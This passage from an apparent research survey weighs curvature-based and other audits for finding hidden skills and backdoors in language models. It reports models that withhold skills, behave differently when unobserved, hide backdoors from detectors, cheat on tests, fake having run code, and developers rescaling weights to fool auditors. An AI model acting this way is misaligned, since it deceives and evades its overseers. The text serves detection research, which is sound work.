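Rarity still matters when the algorithm forms the groups. Michaud and colleagues used a similarity based on angles, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives perpendicular gradients a value of 0.5. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, a group of 1,000 identical gradients that are perpendicular to all the rest then adds an eigenvalue of about 0.09, and a group of ten adds about 0.001. The unrelated tokens dilute the small group much as they dilute a rare skill in the average Hessian. If tokens in different groups had a similarity of zero instead, the usual form of spectral clustering would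 give every group an eigenvalue of 1, whatever its size.

With 400 groups, the average group held 25 tokens, or 0.25% of the sample. Finding ten uses of a skill that appears once per million tokens would take about 10 million tokens and a table of 100 trillion similarities. Even for 10,000 tokens, the gradients of this small model fill about 760 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Michaud and colleagues describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable. The method also assigns each token to only one group, although they found that most tokens seem to depend on several units.

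### Local loss landscape decomposition

Allowing each example to use several directions solves that last problem. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) look for a limited set of directions in weight space that lets them rebuild each example's gradient from just a few of those directions.

They don't use the gradient of the ordinary loss, which vanishes when the network has mastered an example. Their method works as follows:

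1. For each input, pick another input at random and take the network's output on it as a reference.
2. Compute the gradient of the difference between the two outputs with respect to the weights.
3. Express the gradient in terms of the candidate directions, keep only the largest contributions across the batch, and set the rest to zero.
4. Adjust the candidate directions so that the shortened version comes closer to the original gradient.

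A mastered skill still produces a gradient in step 2, because changing the weights it uses would move the output towards or away from the reference.

The method did well on toy networks whose internal structure was known. In one, ten input features shared five hidden units, and each feature contributed to every output with its own coefficients. The method found ten directions, one for each feature. The coefficients read from these directions correlated with the true ones (r² = 0.92), and the error in rebuilding the gradients was 6.4%. In another network, which squared its inputs, moving the weights along one of the directions the method found there mainly changed the output for the matching input.

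They then decomposed one attention block of a language model with 8 million weights, trained on simple children's stories, into 100 directions, with an error of 40%. Many directions had a recognisable role, such as completing "Thank" with "you" or choosing the name of a second character. The ten they chose to display were active on 2.3% to 41% of inputs. A similar decomposition of one block of a small image classifier had an error of 23%, and 40% of its directions were never active.

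None of these circuits is rare by the standards of an audit, and the method's settings make it unlikely to find rare ones. Chrisman and colleagues keep the largest 10% of contributions, so the average direction is necessarily active on 10% of inputs. The method also has only 100 directions, which are chosen to reduce the error over whole batches. A direction used on one input in 10,000 reduces that error very little, so a more common one will usually take its place. Separating the gradients avoids averaging the curvature, but the method still averages over examples when it selects directions.

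### Parameter decomposition

Related methods try to split the weights themselves into parts that add up to the original weights, such that the network needs only a few of the parts for any given input. Apollo Research reports that the first version largely succeeded on toy networks but needed a lot of tuning and partly mixed up separate mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more stable successor, which Goodfire presented as overcoming the brittleness and heavy computation that had limited earlier versions to toy models.

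In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a complete language model with 67 million weights and four layers. They wrote its 24 weight matrices as a sum of 38,912 parts, each the product of one column and one row. They trained a second network to predict, for each token, how much the model needs each part. During training, they removed the parts it predicted were unneeded, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do the most damage, and penalised any change in the model's output. Further penalties kept the number of needed parts small.

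After training, 9,972 parts were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 205 of them per token, so the average live part was needed on 2.1% of tokens. The parts mostly had coherent roles.

The training objective handles rare skills better than the method of Chrisman and colleagues does. Suppose a part is useful on a share p of tokens, where it reduces the output error by b, and each use adds a penalty c. Keeping the part lowers the average error by p·b and raises the average penalty by p·c, so it is worthwhile whenever b is larger than c, regardless of p. An extra penalty on frequent use even favours splitting a common part into rarer ones. The method also did not run out of parts, since about three quarters of them went unused.

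In practice, the training process still has few examples of a rare skill to learn from, and the decomposition isn't accurate enough to guarantee that it preserves such skills. With only the needed parts switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for "needed". The original model had reached losses that low after 8% to 12% of its training. If models learn skills in order of frequency, as Michaud and colleagues propose, the lost performance may be mostly in rare skills.

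The parts also failed the strictest test, in which Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination of seemingly unneeded parts. The output changed moderately after 20 search steps but completely after 160, so some parts that seem unneeded for a token must matter in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue, however, that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

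The linkpost for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. The largest model in the curvature measurements above has 120 billion weights, about 1,800 times as many as the paper's model. If the number of live parts grew in proportion to the number of decomposed weights, the larger model would have about 43 million live parts to interpret.

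### Curvature factors for a single task

When examples of a task are available, K-FAC can summarise the loss curvature on them with little compute. It does not underestimate rare skills on these examples, because every example uses the skill (p = 1), but its other approximations remain.

Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, use such summaries to keep tasks apart in the weights. Fine-tuning a network on a task changes its weights by some amount δ. For small changes, δ shifts the output on any input by about Jδ, where J is again the matrix of output slopes. The average squared shift on another task's examples is therefore

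δᵀGδ, with G = average of JᵀJ,

and G is the Gauss–Newton matrix of that other task for squared error. Adding this quantity to the loss during fine-tuning steers δ into directions that are flat for the other tasks. Computing the K-FAC approximation to G from 128 examples per task took about four minutes for eight image-recognition tasks.

To test how well δ isolates a task, they subtracted it from the original network. For the smallest image model, average accuracy on the target tasks fell from 48.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general set of photographs, fell only from 63.3% to 62.4%. Without the curvature penalty, accuracy fell to 9.3% on the target tasks and 60.5% on ImageNet. Knowing which directions are sharp for other tasks evidently helps confine an edit to one task.

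This is weaker evidence about where the original network stored the skill, because the direction δ came from fine-tuning and other directions might damage the skill as much. The low scores also may not mean the skill is gone. Random guessing among 30 classes gives about 3.4%, so on a task with fewer classes, such a score would be below chance and would mean the edit pushes the network towards wrong answers.

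The size of Jδ on an input also indicates whether fine-tuning affects the model's output on that input. Porrello and colleagues found that, with the curvature penalty, Jδ was clearly larger on a task's own images than on those of other tasks. An auditor with a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning could compute the size of Jδ over a large mixed collection of text and read the passages with the highest values. This might reveal an unexpected skill added by fine-tuning. However, the separation was much less clear without the penalty, which a developer would have had to apply during training.

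### Which methods could find an unnamed skill

| Method | What the auditor must supply | Largest network tested | Could it find a skill nobody named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and basin width | A benchmark for the skill | About 8 billion weights | No |
| Noise test for underperformance | Graded tasks that need the skill | 70 billion weights | No |
| Task-specific K-FAC | Examples of each task | Medium-sized image and text models | Only if fine-tuning added it |
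| Gradient clustering | Mixed text | 19 million weights | Yes, if it is fairly common |
| Local loss landscape decomposition | Mixed text | One block of an 8-million-weight model | Yes, if it is fairly common |
| Parameter decomposition | Mixed text | 67 million weights | Yes, in principle even if it is rare |

The three methods that work from mixed text don't need anyone to label the skill, but the text has to contain it. An auditor needs about 3/p tokens for a 95% chance of including at least one use of a skill with frequency p, or about 3 million tokens for a skill used once in a million. Someone must then examine the resulting group or part and recognise what it does.

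Clustering and gradient decomposition cannot find a skill that the model never uses on the auditor's text. Parameter decomposition is slightly different, because its parts and a small remainder must add up to the original weights. The weights behind an unused skill must therefore be in the parts or the remainder, perhaps in one of the roughly 29,000 parts that the model hardly ever needs. But most of those parts are probably spare capacity, and the auditor could not tell them apart from a part that holds the skill without an input that activates it.

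## What a curvature audit could establish about dangerous capabilities

Nobody seems to have published a standard procedure for a curvature audit, but the existing ways of measuring curvature suggest one:

1. Choose the examples. These could be ordinary text, text on a worrying subject, or a mixture. If possible, the auditor also picks a similar model that lacks the suspected skill, for comparison.
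2. Estimate the outer part of the spectrum with the Lanczos recurrence, which also gives the eigenvectors.
3. Set a noise threshold by splitting the examples in half and measuring each half separately. A real direction should appear in both halves, but a direction that comes from sampling noise should appear in only one.
4. Inspect each direction above the threshold by moving the weights a short way along it and recording which predictions change.
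5. Identify the direction from the examples that drive it. The eigenvalue is the average of the single examples' contributions, which the auditor can calculate in the same way as for the classes of an image classifier.

Suppose one direction stands out with an average curvature of 5 over 1,000 passages. Ten passages about one laboratory technique contribute about 450 each, and the others contribute about 0.5 each. The direction matters for predicting text about the technique, but the high curvature could reflect the technique's vocabulary rather than the ability to carry it out. The auditor could check by adding passages that use the same words but describe the steps incorrectly.

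A rare skill may never reach step 4, because the auditor may have too few examples or too little numerical precision, or there may be thousands of other eigenvalues nearby.

### Tests on planted behaviours

No one seems to have published an experiment that looks for a known dangerous skill in a network's weight Hessian. The closest evidence comes from backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants in a network, usually by poisoning its training data. They appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image.

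*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) argues that the weight Hessian can't reveal this kind of poisoning. In linear regression the Hessian depends only on the inputs, so a trigger affects it only by changing them. If an attacker adds a trigger δ to a share α of the images, the variance along δ rises by about α(1 − α)|δ|². For a mark that raises four pixels by 1 each, this is 0.36 when α is 10% and 0.04 when α is 1%. With p = α and h = |δ|², the p·h rule gives almost the same answer. In a test on handwritten digits, poisoning raised the top eigenvalue only slightly. The argument covers only linear and logistic regression, and a deep network could build a separate mechanism that has much more curvature to handle the trigger.

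Granziol and Flynn had more success with the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. On images of digits, its top eigenvector clearly showed the trigger. But on CIFAR-10, as they poisoned fewer images, the outlier eigenvalue vanished well before the backdoor stopped working. At one learning rate, the backdoor still worked 77% of the time with 0.1% of the images poisoned.

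They also trained GPT-2 to comply with harmful requests when given a password. The parts of the password rose from below 30,000th place to between 57th and 97th in the top eigenvector of the input Hessian. This is a large change, but an auditor reading down the ranking would still see 56 other tokens before reaching any part of the password.

Other researchers have compared the overall sharpness of backdoored and clean models, but their results conflict, so overall sharpness is not a reliable sign of a backdoor. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) and *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) report that backdoored image classifiers have a sharper loss than clean ones. *CLIBE* (2024) reports the opposite for text models, although its measurements come from models with deliberately perturbed weights. Granziol and Flynn also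 cite a study in which writing backdoors directly into the weights made Hessian eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that a planted behaviour, or backdoor, should use flat directions, in which the weights can move without raising the loss on ordinary examples, because it has to leave normal behaviour intact. They tested this on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, using the Hessian of the loss on 50 trusted images. The sharpest 208 directions held 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean images, but reaching 90% for backdoored images took the sharpest 1,605.

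This comparison may exaggerate the effect because the trusted and clean images all showed the same digit. If the backdoored images originally showed other digits, as is usual in such attacks, their gradients would probably have differed even without a trigger. But if the argument is right, an auditor who measures curvature on ordinary examples and inspects only the outliers is looking in the wrong part of the spectrum.

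### Rescaling changes the curvature but not the network

Comparing curvature between models has another problem. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that one can change a network's curvature without changing its output on any input. Take a two-layer network with a single ReLU unit:

f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁x).

Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves f(x) unchanged for every x. Suppose the loss is half the squared error on one example, with x = 1 and a target of 1. Any positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fit this example exactly, and the Hessian at those weights has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²). Its eigenvalues are w₁² + w₂² and 0.

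| w₁ | w₂ | Largest curvature | Eigenvalue if one example in 1,000 uses the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10 |

All three networks have exactly the same skill, but an auditor using a threshold of 1 would detect it only in the third. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling whole layers in deeper ReLU networks can make many eigenvalues arbitrarily large. The same rescaling works in language models wherever two weight matrices multiply with no nonlinearity between them, such as the value and output matrices of an attention layer.

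Ordinary training probably doesn't produce such extreme cases. In the example, gradient descent with small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² almost constant, so weights that start balanced stay balanced. The risk is greater when an auditor compares models from different developers, or when a developer rescales the weights after training to mislead the auditor.

Researchers have proposed corrected measures, including one in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A simple correction multiplies a layer's total curvature by the sum of its squared weights. Rescaling the whole layer doesn't change this product. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) warns that rescaling individual neurons can still change corrected measures. For example, if the network has two ReLU units and all its weights are 1, the product for the first layer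 is 2 × 2 = 4. Rescaling only one unit by a factor of 10 changes the product to 101 × 1.01, or about 102.

Multiplying each entry Hᵢⱼ of the Hessian by wᵢwⱼ avoids this, because the result measures curvature for proportional changes to the weights. All three networks in the table then have the same matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and a largest eigenvalue of 2. This works for any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function, but not for more general changes, such as rotating the space between two matrices that multiply each other.

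For those, the auditor can use the ratio

vᵀG₁v / vᵀG₀v,

where G₁ is the Gauss–Newton matrix on examples of the skill and G₀ is the one on ordinary examples. Any invertible linear change to the weights affects both matrices in the same way, so the largest possible ratio stays the same. The drawback is that G₀ is almost zero in the flat directions, where a rare skill is likely to be. The auditor has to add a small constant to the denominator to keep the ratio finite, and this makes the result depend on the scale of the weights again.

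### When the auditor has examples of the skill

With examples of the skill, the auditor can measure its full curvature h. If h is much larger than in the comparison model, this is some evidence that the network uses particular weights for these examples. But curvature doesn't show how good the network is at the skill, since a low value could mean either mastery or no skill.

The strongest objection to a curvature audit is that the auditor could give the model the examples and grade its answers, which measures performance directly. The experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed also favoured direct testing. Six of the ten research areas they rated most promising concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

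If the model performs badly, the auditor can fine-tune it on the examples and see how quickly it improves. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this test that updates only a random 3% to 25% of the trainable parameters. The idea is that fewer parameters need to be updated for a model to start showing a behaviour it already has.

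Five models with 8 billion weights each were trained to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their responses. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks brought out the behaviour about as often in these models as in control models without it. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights on examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, distinguished all five models from their controls.

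The test also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters sometimes pretends to have run code. Fine-tuning 5% of its parameters gave it a score for this behaviour equal to 64% of the score after full fine-tuning. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search of prompts had failed to bring out.

However, the difference disappears if the auditor trains too large or too small a share of the parameters. Kane and colleagues did not compare the test with other methods in a realistic audit. They also studied tendencies, such as dishonesty, in models already capable of the behaviour. A dangerous skill may be harder to test for, because fine-tuning could teach it to a model that lacked it.

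The main advantage of fine-tuning is that it produces answers people can read and grade, while curvature produces a number and a direction. Fine-tuning can also take less compute. One run of 100 steps with eight examples per step takes 800 gradient computations, while a ten-step curvature spectrum on 200 examples takes 4,000, because each Hessian-vector product needs two gradients per example. But repeated runs can reverse this difference. Kane and colleagues used seven parameter shares, five random seeds and two models for each behaviour in one experiment, which comes to about 56,000 gradient computations at 100 steps per run.

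### When the model withholds the skill

One reply to this objection is that curvature might help when a model hides what it can do. Suppose the right answer to a dangerous question is 3, and a model answers a·w, where w is the strength of its skill and a is a gate it sets to zero to withhold the answer. A skilled model with w = 3 and an unskilled one with w = 0 both answer 0 when a = 0, so asking the question doesn't distinguish them.

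For squared error, the curvature along the gate in the Gauss–Newton matrix is w². This is 9 for the skilled model and 0 for the unskilled one, so curvature reveals the hidden skill. Fine-tuning also reveals it. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the skilled model's gate from 0 to 0.9 and its answer from 0 to 2.7. The unskilled model doesn't change, because both of its gradients are zero.

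The two methods can also fail together. If the gate is a ReLU unit with an input well below zero, a small change to the weights does not change the answer, so the gradient and the curvature are both zero. Noise large enough to open the gate could still reveal the skill, although weight-noise tests have not been reliable in practice.

The reply is therefore fairly weak when the auditor has questions with correct answers. Fine-tuning already exposed the withheld skills in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, but it also produced some false alarms, so a second kind of evidence would be useful. Nobody has tried a curvature test on those models.

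### When the auditor knows the skill but has no examples

An auditor may be worried about a specific skill but have no worked examples of it, perhaps because they are secret or too dangerous to write down. If the auditor can still write the questions, curvature has an advantage over fine-tuning, because the Gauss–Newton matrix uses the model's own predictions and doesn't require the right answers. In the gate example, the auditor can compute the curvature of 9 without knowing that the answer is 3, but would need that answer to fine-tune the model.

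In a real network, though, everything else the model does with the questions also contributes curvature. A positive result would be evidence of the skill only if a similar model without it had much less curvature on the same questions. Even then, the difference could come from the first model's better general grasp of the subject.

If the auditor can't write the questions either, related text is the next best option. Kane and colleagues found that fine-tuning on related examples can be enough. They tested seven models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour. The examples for each model were similar to its hidden behaviour but not the same. For a model sceptical of specific AI laws, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment. The test separated all seven models from the original, but the team had selected models that showed their behaviour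 clearly.

If an audit uses text that is only related to the dangerous skill, a positive curvature result could come from a harmless neighbouring skill, such as ordinary chemistry. A negative result could mean that the text doesn't use the weights the dangerous skill depends on. If all the curvature on the related text lies along one direction, at 60° to the dangerous skill's direction, the curvature along the skill's direction is only a quarter of the curvature along the first.

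### When nobody knows what to look for

A curvature spectrum can be measured on mixed text without assuming a particular hidden behaviour, so a signature in the weights would be most valuable when auditors don't know what to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that detectors for specific kinds of hidden behaviour generally presuppose the behaviour they target.

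A positive result would be a direction driven by an unexpected group of passages, a useful lead that the auditor could follow up by testing the model on similar passages. A negative result would be little evidence that the model lacks a dangerous skill. The skill could be too rare to cross the threshold, it could share its directions with common skills, or the audit text might never call for it. Theoretical work on undetectable backdoors, which *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends to modern networks, shows that some planted behaviours can evade every efficient detection method, even one with full access to the weights.

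Behavioural tests can also search without a fixed list. Rager and colleagues built a program that makes a model begin a list of forbidden topics, then uses each topic to find more. Within 1,000 prompts it found 83% of the 36 topics that one model's developers had trained it to refuse, compared with 77% for asking the model directly. It also found political censorship in a model whose developer had declared it free of censorship after running a fixed test. But although a model can often name the topics it refuses, it may be unable to describe its dangerous skills, or may refuse to.

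Another option is to watch for unusual behaviour while people use the model. The method of Keenan and colleagues needs only a set of trusted examples:

1. Draw many slightly altered copies of the weights that keep the loss on the trusted examples low.
2. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted example and the loss on the model's own answer to a new input.
3. Flag the new input if its loss does not rise and fall together with the losses on the trusted examples.

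The covariance between two losses is approximately gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′, where g and g′ are the two gradients, H is the Hessian on the trusted examples, and β and γ are settings that control how far the copies stray. The inverse gives the most weight to directions of low curvature, where a planted behaviour should be.

On backdoored language models with 2 billion and 8 billion weights, the method rated a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one at least 98% of the time. This held even for a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read activations. The method did much worse on image classifiers with very little poisoned training data. On a scale where 0.5 means no protection and 1 is perfect, its best score fell from 0.93 with 5% of the data poisoned to 0.63 with 0.1%. It works only when the behaviour occurs, so it could monitor a model in use but could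 not find a dormant skill beforehand.

### Spectral signatures in activations

An older method also looks for outliers in a spectrum, but uses the network's activations instead of its curvature. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used it to look for poisoned training images. For each label, they collected the activations of all images with that label and computed the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix. They then removed the images furthest from the average along this eigenvector and retrained the network.

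This works because poisoned images form a cluster of their own. If they make up a share ε of a label's images, and their average differs from that of the clean images by Δ, the separation adds ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² to the variance along Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if |Δ|² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group. This guarantee requires the groups to be 7.7σ apart when 10% of the images are poisoned and 24.5σ apart when 1% are, so rarity makes detection harder here too.

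Before the clean-up, between 74% and nearly 100% of triggered images fooled the network in the main CIFAR-10 tests. Afterwards, the rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method failed on the raw pixels, so the network's processing must have amplified the difference. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same approach to models of computer code, where attacks that poisoned only 1% of the training data succeeded every time.

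Granziol and Flynn cite Tran and colleagues as arguing that backdoors create outliers in the Hessian, but the 2018 experiments examined activations and did not measure a Hessian. In the last layer, each example's Gauss–Newton matrix combines the covariance of its activations with a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more certain. A backdoor that works well makes the network certain, so it can produce little curvature even when it is easy to detect in the activations.

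This method requires the poisoned training data, which outside auditors rarely have. It finds suspicious examples, but someone still has to work out what the network learned from them.

### How other auditing tools score on AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 language models with planted behaviours. Each is a copy of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The four versions of each behaviour combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

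An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
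| Starting the model's answers for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five of the tools used the model's activations, and none used curvature. On the models easiest to audit, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

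The agent often failed to guess the planted behaviour even when it had useful evidence. One such behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. An activation tool picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. An agent using a curvature tool would probably have the same difficulty, because the tool's raw output is even harder to interpret.

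These models would allow a direct test of curvature. Subtracting the original Llama weights from those of an altered model gives the direction δ in which training moved the weights. A single Hessian-vector product then gives the curvature along δ, δᵀHδ/|δ|², on any text. Researchers could compare this curvature on ordinary text and on text that brings out the behaviour, and see whether it rises above the bulk on either. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions with 14 billion weights, on which the test would take less compute. The planted behaviours are mostly tendencies rather than dangerous skills, so researchers would need to plant a dangerous skill in the same way to test the most important case.
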